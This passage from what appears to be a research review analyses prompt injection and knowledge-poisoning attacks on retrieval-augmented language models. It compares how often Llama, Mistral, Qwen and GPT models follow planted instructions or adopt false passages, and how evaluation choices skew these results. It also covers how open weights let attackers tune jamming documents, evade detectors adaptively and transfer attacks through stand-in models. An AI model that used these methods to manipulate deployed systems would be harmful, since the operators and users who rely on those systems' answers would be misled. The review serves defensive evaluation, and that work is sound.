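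All five models in that study answered 82–92% of harmless questions correctly, so an inability to use documents can't explain the differences in safety. Size can't either, since the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4 gave harmful information as often as Llama 3.1 8B (41%), and the 12-billion-parameter Gemma did so nearly twice as often. Models that did better on harmless questions tended to give fewer harmful answers (*r* = −0.70), but with only five models, that correlation could easily be chance.

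### Own knowledge against the documents

A false passage creates a knowledge conflict when it contradicts something the model learned in training. The evidence on Llama and Mistral goes against the expectation that a model that relies more on its own knowledge will better resist false passages. Mistral v0.3 fell back on its own knowledge far more often than Llama 3 8B, yet in the DenialRAG experiments plain false statements misled it more often than they misled Llama 3.1 8B.

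The two tests probably measure different things. Llama's near-zero score with random documents may come from following the prompt rather than from believing the text. The score also depends on how much a model knows, not only on how readily it uses that knowledge. With random documents, Llama 3 70B answered 6.7% of the questions correctly and Llama 2 70B 21.1%, both well above the smaller models in their families. Larger models know more, so they can answer more questions correctly even if they are no more likely to use their own knowledge.

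*Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison, although it involves no retrieval. It examines factual sycophancy, in which a model gives up a correct fact to agree with a claim in its prompt, and compares base models with their instruction-tuned versions across a range of sizes. Size, together with its interaction with instruction tuning, accounted for about 63% of the variation the analysis could explain (margin of error 42–78%). Instruction tuning had little consistent effect across sizes, and the direction of its effect reversed between small and large models. A result for an 8-billion-parameter Llama may therefore be weak evidence of how instruction tuning affects the 70-billion-parameter one.

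### Are more capable models easier to inject?

The best-known claim on this question comes from *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (Yi, Kiciman and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the BIPIA benchmark. Its 86,250 test prompts contain instructions planted at the start, middle or end of emails, web pages, tables, news articles and answers to programming questions. The benchmark puts this text straight into the prompt, without a retriever. The paper compared the attack success rates of 25 models with their Elo ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models.

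Higher-rated models followed the planted instructions more often, with a correlation of 0.64. GPT-4 followed them 31% of the time and GPT-3.5 26%, while no other model exceeded 19%. On the programming task, a model's rating was not correlated with how often it followed them (−0.03). Yi and colleagues suggest that models with a better grasp of language also follow an attacker's instructions more effectively.

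The overall result depends heavily on the two OpenAI models. Among the other 23 models in the published table, the correlation falls to about 0.40, just short of statistical significance. The trend is clearer within families than across them.

| Family | 7B | 13B | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 10.5% | 12.9% | 16.2% (33B) |
| Llama 2 Chat | 15.0% | 16.8% | 18.7% (70B) |
| WizardLM, another Llama descendant | Not tested | 7.9% | 8.0% (70B) |
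| Mistral | 9.7% | None | None |

Larger versions of Vicuna and Llama 2 followed hidden instructions more often than smaller ones, but larger versions of WizardLM did not. Among the 13-billion-parameter models derived from Meta's early models, the rate ranged from 8% for Alpaca and WizardLM to 14% for GPT4All-Snoozy, so fine-tuning mattered at least as much as the base model. At 7 billion parameters, Llama had the highest rate, followed by Vicuna and then Mistral. Later researchers found the same order with Llama 3 8B, so the tendency of Llama models to follow hidden instructions has persisted into a newer generation.

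Later researchers have both supported and contradicted the broader claim. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), a study of training models to resist prompt injection, compares Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B before any such training. Llama 3.3 70B, the most capable, had the highest ASR on every benchmark. The comparison assumes that Meta trained all three in similar ways, which outsiders can't check. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) covers models that rank search results, where an attacker wants to move a document up the list. Larger models were usually easier to manipulate. Vulnerability rose steadily with size in Gemma 3 but irregularly in Qwen 3, and it was much more closely related to size for one of the two attacks than for the other.

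By contrast, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Readable Before Actionable*, found no steady trend in ASR across five sizes of Qwen 2.5. The ASR was 32% at 0.5 billion parameters, 38% at 1.5 billion, 37% at 3 billion, 47% at 7 billion and 43% at 14 billion. Llama 3.1 8B is nearly the same size as the 7-billion Qwen and did equally well on the harmless version of the task, but its ASR was only 27%, so neither size nor skill at the task can explain the 20-point gap.

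The largest test of recent models found no reliable link between capability and robustness either. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. An attack counted only if the model carried out the harmful action and its final reply met conditions that usually included hiding what had happened. Attack success rate had a weak, non-significant correlation of −0.31 with scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on GPQA, but attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time on Gemini and 4.8% on Kimi. Within the Claude 4.5 family, the more capable models were more robust, with attacks succeeding 1.3% of the time on Haiku and 0.5% on Opus. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the family and its training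 recipe matter more than capability.

In *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark from October, attacks succeeded 26.3% of the time on GPT-5, 12.6% on the newer GPT-5.4 and 8.4% on the small GPT-5-Nano. The family name alone may therefore be an unreliable guide to how a model will behave.

These findings are consistent if capability makes a model better at following any instruction and specific training can teach it to ignore some of them. The models in BIPIA had little or no such training, so capability had the larger effect. Recent closed models probably differ mostly in how well their developers have trained them against injection, which would hide any effect of capability. For an operator choosing between sizes of Llama 3, the safer assumption is that the BIPIA pattern holds and the larger model is more likely to follow injected instructions.

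### The chat template

Marker tokens differ between families, so the template could cause some of the differences in how the families behave. Moving text within a template can certainly matter. When Anderson and colleagues put the retrieved documents into Llama 3's system prompt, the same weights almost stopped confirming which documents were in the store. BIPIA offers weaker evidence. Llama 2 13B obeyed planted instructions 30% of the time when summarising but 11–13% when answering questions about emails, web pages or tables. Yi and colleagues think this may be because the summarisation prompts ended with the article, while most of the other prompts ended with the user's question, though the tasks differ in other ways too.

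Role markers may influence a model less than the style of the text does. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026), Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell wrapped identical passages in five different role markers and trained classifiers to identify, from a model's internal activations, which role it had assigned to the text. When the marker and the writing style indicated different roles, the assigned role matched the style. A passage inside a document that reads like a user's request can therefore gain some of a user's authority, whatever the template.

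But recognising an instruction and acting on it are separate steps. Yu, Xing and colleagues trained a similar classifier to tell commands that the user had authorised from commands that were only text to process. On both Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it ranked a random authorised command above a random piece of data 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This held even after they reversed the link between quotation marks and role so that the classifier could not rely on formatting. The distinction is equally readable in the two models, so the 20-point gap in obedience probably arises later, when the model produces its response.

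Their experiments on Qwen support this. In a test where the model had to name one of two tools, they altered the activations along the direction that separates instructions from data. The change had almost no effect in the early and middle layers of the 28-layer model, but in layers 18 to 22 it reversed 82–98% of the choices. In a more realistic test, where an agent read attack messages in a simulated Slack workspace, editing along the same direction lowered the attack success rate only from 34.6% to 33.8%. A direction estimated from successful and failed attacks in that setting lowered it to 21.2%. Whether an attack succeeds in practice therefore depends on more than the model's general distinction between instructions and data.

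### What changes when an operator adapts the model

Operators seldom run a model exactly as its developer released it. They may fine-tune it on company data, compress it to fit a cheaper graphics card, or write a new system prompt, and each change could make the model behave differently than it did in published tests.

Zephyr is an extreme case of what fine-tuning can do to refusals. *Meta-SecAlign* shows that modest fine-tuning can also change how a model treats instructions in documents. It uses LoRA, a method that leaves the original weights *W* alone and trains a small correction to them:

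*W*′ = *W* + (*α*/*r*) *BA*

Here *A* and *B* are small matrices, *r* is their inner dimension and *α* sets the strength of the correction. Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama on about 19,000 examples took less than half an hour on eight high-end GPUs. On the 70-billion-parameter model, raising *α* after training generally lowered the ASR, with little change in the model's usefulness. A company that fine-tunes on its own documents adjusts the same weights without aiming to lower the ASR, and could make the model either more or less obedient. None of these research groups fine-tuned a model on ordinary business text, the most common case, and repeated the tests.

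Quantisation means storing each weight with fewer bits. A 14.8-billion-parameter model needs about 30 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight and about 7 gigabytes at 4 bits. Yu, Xing and colleagues compressed their largest Qwen to fit it on a 24-gigabyte card. It kept its perfect score on the harmless task, and its ASR was 4.5 points below that of the uncompressed 7-billion version. But the two models differ in both size and precision, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of compression. The compressed Mistral in ChatRTX followed instructions in planted documents, which shows only that compression does not prevent injection. Measuring its effect would require running the same model at both precisions on the same attacks.

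Sampling settings seem to matter less. When Yu, Xing and colleagues raised the randomness of Qwen 7B's output from none to a typical level, the attack success rate rose from 46% to 52%, a difference within the margin of error for 300 prompts.

A new system prompt is the easiest change to make, but its effect varies by model. With Mistral's optional safety prompt, the original release declined every request in Jiang and colleagues' test. Jaiswal and colleagues gave six small models a stricter prompt, which stated that users could not override its rules, and tried 74 elaborate jailbreak prompts. The smaller Qwen and DeepSeek models complied with almost none, while Llama 3.2 3B complied with about 39%. They tested five defences on these prompts but did not test the models without any defence, so the 39% could be a large improvement for Llama or none at all.

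## How far can the comparisons be trusted?

An attack success rate (ASR) depends on the researchers' choices as well as on the model. They pick the questions, choose a wrong answer for each, write the false text and decide how many versions of it to insert. A scoring rule, which can be a simple text search or a second language model acting as a judge, then labels each reply a success or a failure.

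Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, treat an ASR as an estimate of an unknown probability. They argue that comparing two ASRs makes sense only if both estimate the same quantity and the scoring is accurate. In one jailbreak comparison they examined, a new method had an ASR of 89% and an older one 31%, but the new method got 392 tries at each request and the older one got one. A model with a 1% chance of complying on each try has a 98% chance of complying at least once in 392 tries.

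RAG studies have a milder version of this problem. *Logic Hijacking of RAG* (2026) scores an attack only on questions where the retriever returned the planted document, whereas Zhurekbay and colleagues count every question. The first method gives the same attack a higher score if the retriever misses the document for some questions.

### Mentioning the false answer or endorsing it

Zhurekbay and colleagues count an attack as successful if the reply contains the attacker's answer. *PURPOSE* (2026), a study of attacks that present false claims as updates, describes a stricter rule from earlier work, under which the reply must contain the false answer and not the true one. DenialRAG's passages name both answers, so a reply of "24 episodes, not 23" would be a success under the first rule and a failure under the second. The stricter rule also counts every successful attack as a failure when the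 wording of the false answer includes the true one.

*Prevented is Not Protected* (Dahal and Xiong, 2026) measured how much the scoring rule matters once a system has a defence. Dahal and Xiong ran the PoisonedRAG attack on 100 questions each from HotpotQA and Natural Questions, with Llama 3 8B as the main generator. For each question they saved four answers, one for each combination of clean or poisoned corpus and defence on or off. One defence was TrustRAG, which filters out suspicious passages and has the model check the rest against its own knowledge. The table shows how many of the 100 HotpotQA answers contained the attacker's string.

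| Corpus | No defence | TrustRAG |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 17 | 29 |
| One poisoned passage per question | 60 | 60 |

TrustRAG seems to have done nothing against the attack, but it changed 40 of the 100 answers. Dahal and Xiong describe the changes with four quantities:

- *P*, prevention, is the share of questions where the defence removes the attacker's string from the answer. Here it is 20%.
- *J*, introduction, is the share where the defence adds the string to an answer that did not have it. This is also 20%.
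- *N* = *P* − *J* is the net reduction, which is 0.
- *H* is the increase on the clean corpus, where there is no attack. It is 29 − 17 = 12 percentage points.

A report that gave only prevention would say that TrustRAG stopped 20 of 60 successful attacks.

Dahal and Xiong then read all 40 changed answers. They confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14 introductions, the model mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting it. GPT-4o-mini judged whether each reply endorsed the false answer. It found 35 endorsements without TrustRAG and 11 with it, and was uncertain about another 9 and 10 replies, respectively. Even if all the uncertain replies were endorsements, TrustRAG would have roughly halved the attacker's successes, from 44 to 21.

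Changing the scoring rule reversed the ranking of two defences, TrustRAG and KeywordAgg, on Natural Questions. The attacker's string appeared in 46 answers with TrustRAG and 42 with KeywordAgg, but the judge found that 7 answers with TrustRAG and 20 with KeywordAgg endorsed it.

In a sample of 100 answers that Dahal and Xiong weighted toward difficult cases, the judge agreed with human readers on 64 of the 69 where it gave a definite verdict on endorsement, but it was uncertain about 26 others. It also could not determine whether 147 of TrustRAG's 200 answers to clean HotpotQA questions were correct. TrustRAG may therefore have lowered endorsement partly by making the answers vaguer.

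The judge does better on simpler material. Lu and colleagues had three researchers label 300 answers from their attack, and the judge model agreed with the majority on 285. The ASR based on the judge's labels was within three points of the human figure on each dataset. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) scored a defence with both string matching and a judge, and the defence did better than the alternatives under both methods, although the values differed. The choice of scoring method probably matters most when a defence makes the model discuss the conflict between its sources.

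The text search gave a much higher figure than the judge for undefended Llama 3 (60 against 35 to 44). Zhurekbay and colleagues use the same kind of search, so their percentages probably overstate how often Llama and Mistral adopted the false answer. Dahal and Xiong do not report judged endorsement for Mistral, so it is unclear whether using a judge would shrink or widen the gap between the two models.

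Ordinary software errors can have effects just as large. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's test program saved only the first line of KeywordAgg's replies, and the count of successful attacks on HotpotQA was 23 with one poisoned passage and 26 with five. With the complete replies, the counts were 60 and 91.

### When scoring errors differ between models

A scoring rule that makes the same mistakes on every model shifts all the figures in a similar way. If its mistakes depend on the model, it can create a gap that doesn't exist. Chouldechova and colleagues write the expected result as

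expected ASR = TPR × *α* + FPR × (1 − *α*)

Here *α* is the true success rate, TPR is the share of real successes that the scorer labels as successes, and FPR is the share of failures that it labels as successes. In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is right 80% of the time on each, but the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%. This happens when TPR and FPR are 76% and 16% for the first system and 90% and 30% for the second. When the scorer is a text search, a model that tends to explain both sides of a conflict will have a higher FPR than one that answers in two words.

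Judges of harmful content disagree even more. Indira Saravanan and Fraser had three classifiers label the same replies and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Meta's Llama Guard and the Allen Institute's WildGuard agreed with each other at 0.66, but Google's ShieldGemma agreed with them at only 0.47 and 0.48. The differences were largest in particular categories, such as fraud, where Llama Guard flagged 14.8% of replies, WildGuard 16.2% and ShieldGemma 0.2%. This is probably because none of ShieldGemma's four policies specifically covers fraud. Averaged over many replies, the three still showed broadly similar trends.

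Errors by the judge, Llama Guard 2, could affect the results of the harmful-question tests by An and colleagues. With documents attached, it rated Mistral v0.2's answers unsafe about 13 percentage points more often than Llama 3 8B's. If it recognised unsafe answers equally well for both models, it would have had to mislabel safe Mistral answers about 13 points more often than safe Llama ones to produce the whole gap. That is possible, but it would be a large difference for one classifier.

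Poorly chosen test questions can also distort comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published test in which Vicuna 7B complied with 52% of 160 supposedly harmful requests and Llama 2 7B with 31%. The requests included advice on using adult dating apps, which no reasonable policy forbids. Vicuna may have seemed less safe partly because it was more willing to answer legitimate questions.

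### What 100 questions can show

In the DenialRAG experiments, a bare false assertion succeeded against Mistral 7B on 68 of 100 Natural Questions queries and against Llama 3.1 8B on 56. If the two results are independent samples, the 95% margin of error for the gap is

1.96 × √(0.68 × 0.32 / 100 + 0.56 × 0.44 / 100) ≈ 0.13

The gap is 12 points and the margin of error is about 13, so chance could explain it. For direct injection, the rates were 50% on Mistral and 84% on Llama. Chance can't plausibly explain that 34-point gap, because the margin of error is about 12 points.

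Adding the three datasets together gives 300 questions per model and smaller margins. The table shows the results in percentages and percentage points.

| Type of passage | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gap | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare assertion | 67.3 | 52.7 | 14.7 | 7.8 |
| Invented citations | 84.7 | 78.7 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Claimed update | 77.3 | 71.7 | 5.7 | 7.0 |
| Direct injection | 49.3 | 87.0 | 37.7 | 6.8 |
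| Explicit denial | 89.7 | 85.7 | 4.0 | 5.3 |

The evidence supports two differences between the models: Llama obeys injected instructions more often, and Mistral accepts bare assertions more often. Dahal and Xiong's figures support the result on bare assertions. With one poisoned passage, the attacker's string appeared in 80% of Mistral's HotpotQA answers and 60% of Llama 3 8B's. On Natural Questions, it appeared in 72% and 64%. For the other three kinds of passage, the data aren't enough to tell whether the models differ.

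A paired test could change some of these conclusions. When two models answer the same questions, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing them question by question, because some questions are easier to attack than others whichever model answers. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual choice is McNemar's test, which the library *evalci* (2026) includes. The test compares the number of questions on which the attack succeeded only against the first model with the number on which it succeeded only against the second.

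The 12-point gap on Natural Questions gives only the difference between the number of questions where the attack fooled Mistral alone and the number where it fooled Llama alone. If those numbers were 30 and 18, as independence would predict, the gap could still be due to chance. If they were 20 and 8, it would be statistically significant (*p* ≈ 0.04). The injection gap would be significant however the results were paired, because its margin of error could not exceed about 14 points. Zhurekbay and colleagues report only totals, so nobody can run the paired test from the paper.

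Pairing does not correct for dependence between questions. In Dahal and Xiong's experiments, groups of ten questions share their injected passages, and they allowed for this by resampling whole groups. By the text-search measure, TrustRAG's net reduction was 0 points, with an interval from −12 to 13, so the defence could have helped or hurt noticeably.

The comparisons between model families vary widely in sample size. Chaudhari and colleagues used only 25 queries for each trigger in *Phantom*. Counting each query once, the margin of error for the Xbox command is about 23 points, so Llama 3's 17-point lead over Vicuna in obeying it could be chance, but its leads of 31 and 79 points on the other two triggers could not. An and colleagues asked 5,592 harmful questions, which gives a margin of error of one or two points, so the judge is the larger source of doubt in their results.

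### The number of false texts

Dahal and Xiong also tested detectors that examine the similarity scores of the retrieved passages and make the system abstain if the pattern looks unusual. They set the threshold so that about 1% of clean questions would trigger the detectors. With one poisoned passage per HotpotQA question, the best detectors caught 59 of the 60 answers containing the attacker's string, but with five poisoned passages they caught none of the 96.

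A single poisoned passage that opens with the user's question scores far above the genuine ones, so it stands out. With five, poisoned passages filled every place in the results, leaving no genuine passages to compare them with. Detection failed in the same way with Mistral 7B, where one of these detectors caught 78 of 80 with one poisoned passage and 0 of 100 with five.

TrustRAG has the opposite weakness. With five passages, it cut the number of HotpotQA answers containing the attacker's string from 96 to 32. This weakness probably explains much of the disagreement between two other studies, both of which used GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, false texts filled nearly all five places, and TrustRAG cut CorruptRAG's ASR from 88% to 4%. Zhurekbay and colleagues inserted one text, and the ASR fell only from 79% to 66%. Testing a defence with only one number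 of false texts can therefore greatly overstate or understate its effect.

### The same questions, corpora and retriever

Most of these experiments use the same few sources. Natural Questions and HotpotQA both draw on Wikipedia, as do both of the main studies of harmful questions. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left privacy out of their benchmark because a public encyclopedia shouldn't contain private information, but privacy is one of the first things a hospital would want to test.

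How researchers select questions also affects the results. Zhurekbay and colleagues keep only questions the system answers correctly before the attack, while Zhang and colleagues keep those for which it does not already give the attacker's answer. Some filter is reasonable, since in Dahal and Xiong's unfiltered test, 17% of Llama 3's HotpotQA answers contained the attacker's string even without an attack. But keeping only correctly answered questions removes those on which the model was unsure, which may be the easiest to attack. If researchers filter separately for each generator, the models also face different questions.

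*Ranking Is Not Deciding* (Kumar and Sahaym, 2026) audited 21 published evaluations of RAG defences. Eleven used exactly 100 questions per dataset, and at least eight used poisoned texts that contained the target question word for word, as PoisonedRAG's do. Twelve did not report how often the defence removed harmless documents at the setting it would use in practice.

Kumar and Sahaym's experiments show how much a defence can depend on the question copied into the poisoned texts. They rebuilt RAGuard, a filter that scores individual passages, and tested it on PoisonedRAG's original texts for Natural Questions, where it missed 19% of them. When they deleted only the copied question, the retriever still returned 93% of the texts, but RAGuard missed 76%. In one of the other audited evaluations, the poisoned texts were 119–162 words long and every genuine passage was exactly 100, so word count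 alone separated them almost perfectly.

A filter's behaviour on Wikipedia is also a poor guide to its behaviour on other collections. The first stage of TrustRAG removed 15% of harmless documents in the Wikipedia-based test, 1% in a medical collection and 67% in a financial one. These tests used only 40 questions per collection, and Kumar and Sahaym generated the poisoned texts for the medical and financial collections themselves. Even so, the filter would have been nearly unusable for an operator with financial documents.

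Researchers often pair Contriever with dot-product similarity, which, unlike cosine similarity, does not correct for the length of the vectors. Zhang and colleagues found dot-product similarity more vulnerable than cosine, especially when the attacker could see the retriever's parameters. Jung and colleagues also found that the retriever mattered more than the model family, so a gap of a few points between families in a Contriever test may not hold for an operator who uses a different retriever.

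### Attackers who know the defence

An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence. Zhurekbay and colleagues assume an attacker who does not know which defence is running, so their results for defended systems are closer to a best case for the operator.

Some researchers do test adaptive attacks, but often mild ones. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025), which introduced RAGuard, had GPT-4 paraphrase the poisoned texts and had people rewrite them by hand. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own detector against a harsher attack. Their attacker started from a genuine passage, changed the target fact, then swapped words to get the text past the detector, using at most 500 test queries per document. The detector passed 97.7% of the resulting documents.

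Adaptive attacks don't always do more damage. *ReliabilityRAG* (2025) describes a defence that looks for contradictions between passages, and tests it against an injected instruction that was more likely to get past this check. That instruction did less harm than an ordinary one, even on a system with no defence, so attackers may have to accept a weaker attack to avoid detection.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) combines several defences and cut PoisonedRAG's ASR on Natural Questions from 79% to 1%. It also tested attacks designed with knowledge of these defences and found that the defences could fail together, because they all relied on the same retrieved passages.

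## What does an attacker gain from public weights?

An attacker who has downloaded the model behind the library's assistant can compute gradients, which show how small changes to a text would alter the probability of a particular output, and use them to tune a planted document. They can also test drafts on a private copy without paying fees, reaching a query limit or being noticed by the operator. If the library uses a published defence, such as a filter that flags suspicious passages, they can download that too and study how it works.

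Many retrievers are also open-weight, so an operator who uses a closed generator may still search the documents with a model that the attacker can download.

### What gradients add

Zou and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from knowing the retriever's parameters by running PoisonedRAG in two versions. The black-box version copies the user's question to the start of each false text, while the white-box version uses the retriever's gradients to tune that opening. With PaLM 2 as the generator, both versions had an attack success rate of 97% on Natural Questions. On HotpotQA, the black-box version reached 99% and the white-box version 94%. Both averaged 94% across all eight generators and all three datasets.

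Gradients raised the ASR in some tests, such as from 88% to 96% for Vicuna 7B on Natural Questions, and lowered it in others, such as from 91% to 74% for Llama 2 13B on MS-MARCO. They did improve retrieval. On Natural Questions, the retriever returned all of the attacker's texts instead of 96% of them. Zou and colleagues suspect that tuning slightly garbled the texts, and that the copied question also helps to persuade the generator. The attack without gradients already succeeded almost every time, so gradients might add more against a retriever that is harder to fool.

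The generator's gradients are of little use on their own. Zou and colleagues also adapted a gradient method from jailbreak research that tunes a text to force a chosen reply. Its attack success rate was 1–2% because the retriever didn't return the text.

Once a document reaches the generator, tuning helps mainly when the model doesn't follow a plain command. In *Phantom*, a plain command made all four open-weight models say "I don't know" on 67–100% of questions, so Chaudhari and colleagues did no tuning for that goal. They needed tuning to get insults and threats, which a plain command never produced.

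The results for jamming are similar. In a comparison by Shafran and colleagues, attacks guided only by the system's replies jammed 33–45% of questions on average, and attacks guided by Llama 2 7B's internal probabilities jammed 37–45%. There is no sign that seeing inside the model helped, though the comparison used only 20 questions.

The strongest evidence that access to a model's internals helps an attacker comes from *NeuroGenPoisoning* (Zhu, Fiondella and colleagues, 2025). They found the internal units that react most strongly to false passages, then rewrote the passages over several rounds, keeping those that activated these units most. Across Llama 2 7B, two sizes of Vicuna and Gemma 7B, the share of false passages that made the model give the wrong answer rose from 41–48% to 88–95%. The passages also became slightly more fluent, so a filter that looks for gibberish would be unlikely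 to catch them.

These figures are success rates per passage, not per question. An attacker who needs only one working passage could test several and keep the best, so raising the success rate from 45% to 90% matters less than it seems. The method helps more with the minority of questions on which every early passage failed. Zhu and colleagues also put the passages straight into the prompt, so their results don't measure retrieval. The comparison of first and last rounds measures the combined effect of the repeated rewriting and the inside information.

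### What rehearsal adds

An attacker hardly needs to test ordinary false passages on the target model first. Zou and colleagues had GPT-4 write each passage, checked whether a model that read it gave the wrong answer, and tried again if it didn't. This took between one and three attempts on average, and they never used the generator under attack.

Creating a blocker document takes thousands of test queries, but an attacker with a private copy of the model could run them unseen. Based on the published timings, creating one document for a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 21 minutes on two data-centre graphics cards.

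However, the weights don't give the attacker the whole system, since an outsider can't download the system prompt or a hospital's protocols. Shafran and colleagues tuned each blocker document on a system with the same corpus as the one they attacked. They leave open whether a document tuned with a slightly different corpus would still work.

An attacker needs few resources to test and refine text against a retriever in advance, whether or not its weights are public. Chang and colleagues spent about 21 cents per prefix with a commercial embedding service, and each prefix took 1.6 minutes on one graphics card with the open-weight Contriever. Keeping the embedding model closed therefore does little to hinder the attacker. The search sent up to 150,000 trial texts per question, but they went to the company that sells the embedding service, so the operator of the RAG system would see none of them.

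### Attacks tuned on the wrong model

An attacker who doesn't know which model an operator runs has to tune the attack on one model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the operator's model. Shafran and colleagues tested this by changing the generator and keeping the retriever and corpus the same. The table gives the percentage of Natural Questions queries jammed. Each range covers the three kinds of refusal, and the ranges in the last column also cover the five other models.

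| Model under attack | Document tuned on that model | Document tuned on another model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 60–72 | 1–16 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53–55 | 0–9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59–69 | 13–19 |
| Vicuna 7B | 44–46 | 0–8 |
| Vicuna 13B | 34–40 | 2–12 |
| Mistral 7B | 32–44 | 0–8 |

Jamming documents lose most of their effect when the attacker tunes them on a model other than the target. Llama 3.1 was the easiest to jam with documents tuned on other models, but shared ancestry probably explains little of this. Documents tuned on Mistral jammed it 17–19% of the time, at least as often as those tuned on Llama 2. Documents tuned on Llama 3.1 jammed the other five models at most 8% of the time.

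Documents tuned on Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters transferred poorly, even to larger Llama 3.1 models. They jammed the 70-billion-parameter model on 0–1% of questions and the 405-billion-parameter model on 3–6%. No set of documents jammed more than 13% of questions on either of these models or on six closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Shafran and colleagues point out that a jailbreaker writes most of the prompt, whereas a blocker document competes with four genuine passages. They expect that tuning on several models at once would help, but did not test it.

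A string tuned on one model can also do harm on another. Chaudhari and colleagues tuned strings on Vicuna 7B and Gemma 7B for the command to express hatred, then tested them on the other models. The table shows their results in per cent, averaged over the three triggers.

| Model under attack | Plain command | String tuned on that model | String tuned on Vicuna 7B | String tuned on Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
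| Vicuna 7B | 48 | 86 | – | 33 |
| Gemma 7B | 44 | 83 | 40 | – |
| Gemma 2B | 86 | Not needed | 60 | 68 |
| Llama 3 8B | 90 | Not needed | 90 | 90 |

Strings tuned on a model other than the one attacked did no better than the plain command on any of the four models, and clearly worse on the smaller Gemma. Chaudhari and colleagues present the results as evidence that the attack transfers, but only the plain command seems to have transferred.

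Chaudhari and colleagues' tests on closed models support the same conclusion. A document containing a plain command to refuse made GPT-3.5 Turbo refuse 51–68% of questions and GPT-4 refuse 11–25%. They attribute the lower rates than on open-weight models partly to the lack of gradients for the closed models. But they had not used the generator's gradients for this command on the open-weight models either, so the gap must come from the models themselves.

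### Open models as stand-ins for closed ones

Some researchers use an open-weight model to prepare attacks on a closed one. In *Token-Level Precise Attack on RAG*, Li, Zhang and Zhang (2026) attacked a system with GPT-4o as the generator and Contriever as the retriever. They had a small open-weight model rewrite genuine passages to make them misleading, and kept the versions that most lowered that model's probability of giving the right answer. The table gives the percentage of 100 questions per dataset that GPT-4o still answered correctly when the attacker did not know the retriever. TriviaQA and PopQA are two further sets of factual questions.

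| Stand-in model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 82 | 97 | 92 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 68 | 78 | 48 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 65 | 56 | 28 |
| Mistral 7B | 45 | 58 | 7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 55 | 68 | 32 |

Mistral 7B was the best stand-in on two of the three datasets. With Mistral as the stand-in, GPT-4o scored 52% on both Natural Questions and TriviaQA, and 9% on PopQA. Knowing the retriever's parameters gave no consistent advantage.

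The attack depended partly on seeing the genuine passages. When Mistral wrote false passages from the question alone, GPT-4o answered 68% of Natural Questions correctly, compared with 45% when Mistral could see the genuine ones. Testing passages on Qwen 2.5 7B also did not reliably predict their effect on GPT-4o. Every passage tuned on Qwen for Natural Questions made Qwen less likely to give the right answer, yet GPT-4o still got 65% of the questions right. The attacker only wanted the answer to be wrong, which is easier than getting a particular wrong answer.

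Li and colleagues also had the same small models write PoisonedRAG texts without tuning. GPT-4o then scored 66% on Natural Questions, 79% on TriviaQA and 35% on PopQA, averaged over the four models. The tuned passages lowered those scores by another 6 to 14 points, so most of the damage came from false text written without tuning.

Most other work on stand-ins concerns jailbreaks, in which the user types the whole attack and there are no documents. Researchers disagree about how well these attacks transfer. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) argues that transfer is a major weakness, because no black-box method can produce a single text that unlocks any harmful request on large frontier models, but an attacker can tune such a text on Llama or Gemma and reuse it. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) argues that jailbreaks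 made on open models do not transfer reliably to proprietary ones. A tuned string works by drawing a model's attention away from the harmful words. In one example, the importance the model gave to the string fell from 63% to 35% when the researchers moved it to another model.

The kind of text an attack uses may explain much of the disagreement. In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), readable jailbreaks that had worked on Vicuna transferred better than gradient-tuned strings to every model except GPT-3.5. The suggested reason is that readable prompts exploit weaknesses that models share because they learned from similar data. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026), which builds its attacks from simulated conversations, also reports high success on closed models after tuning on a single open one.

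GPT-3.5 is also an exception in a second experiment. *TAO-Attack* (2026) describes an attack string tuned on Vicuna 7B that succeeded on 82% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo but had low success rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. Vicuna learned its conversational style from ChatGPT transcripts, so it may be an unusually close stand-in for GPT-3.5 but not for other models.

How well a model resists attacks also affects how useful it is as a stand-in for closed models. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe* (2025), prompts developed on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 27B transferred to closed models much better than prompts developed on weaker models, which cruder prompts could break. If this holds generally, Meta's heavy refusal training has made Llama 3.1 a better stand-in. However, the result concerns jailbreaks, and in the RAG experiment by Li and colleagues, Mistral worked best as a stand-in despite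 its light refusal training.

Attacks on retrievers also transfer unevenly between models. Chang and colleagues found that document prefixes tuned on one Qwen embedding model worked well on others in the family, but those tuned on the smallest Qwen model succeeded against OpenAI's embedding model only 10% of the time. Prefixes tuned on OpenAI's model succeeded 74% of the time on average across the models they tried. They suspect that a successful attacker needs some knowledge of the retriever, or a good guess.

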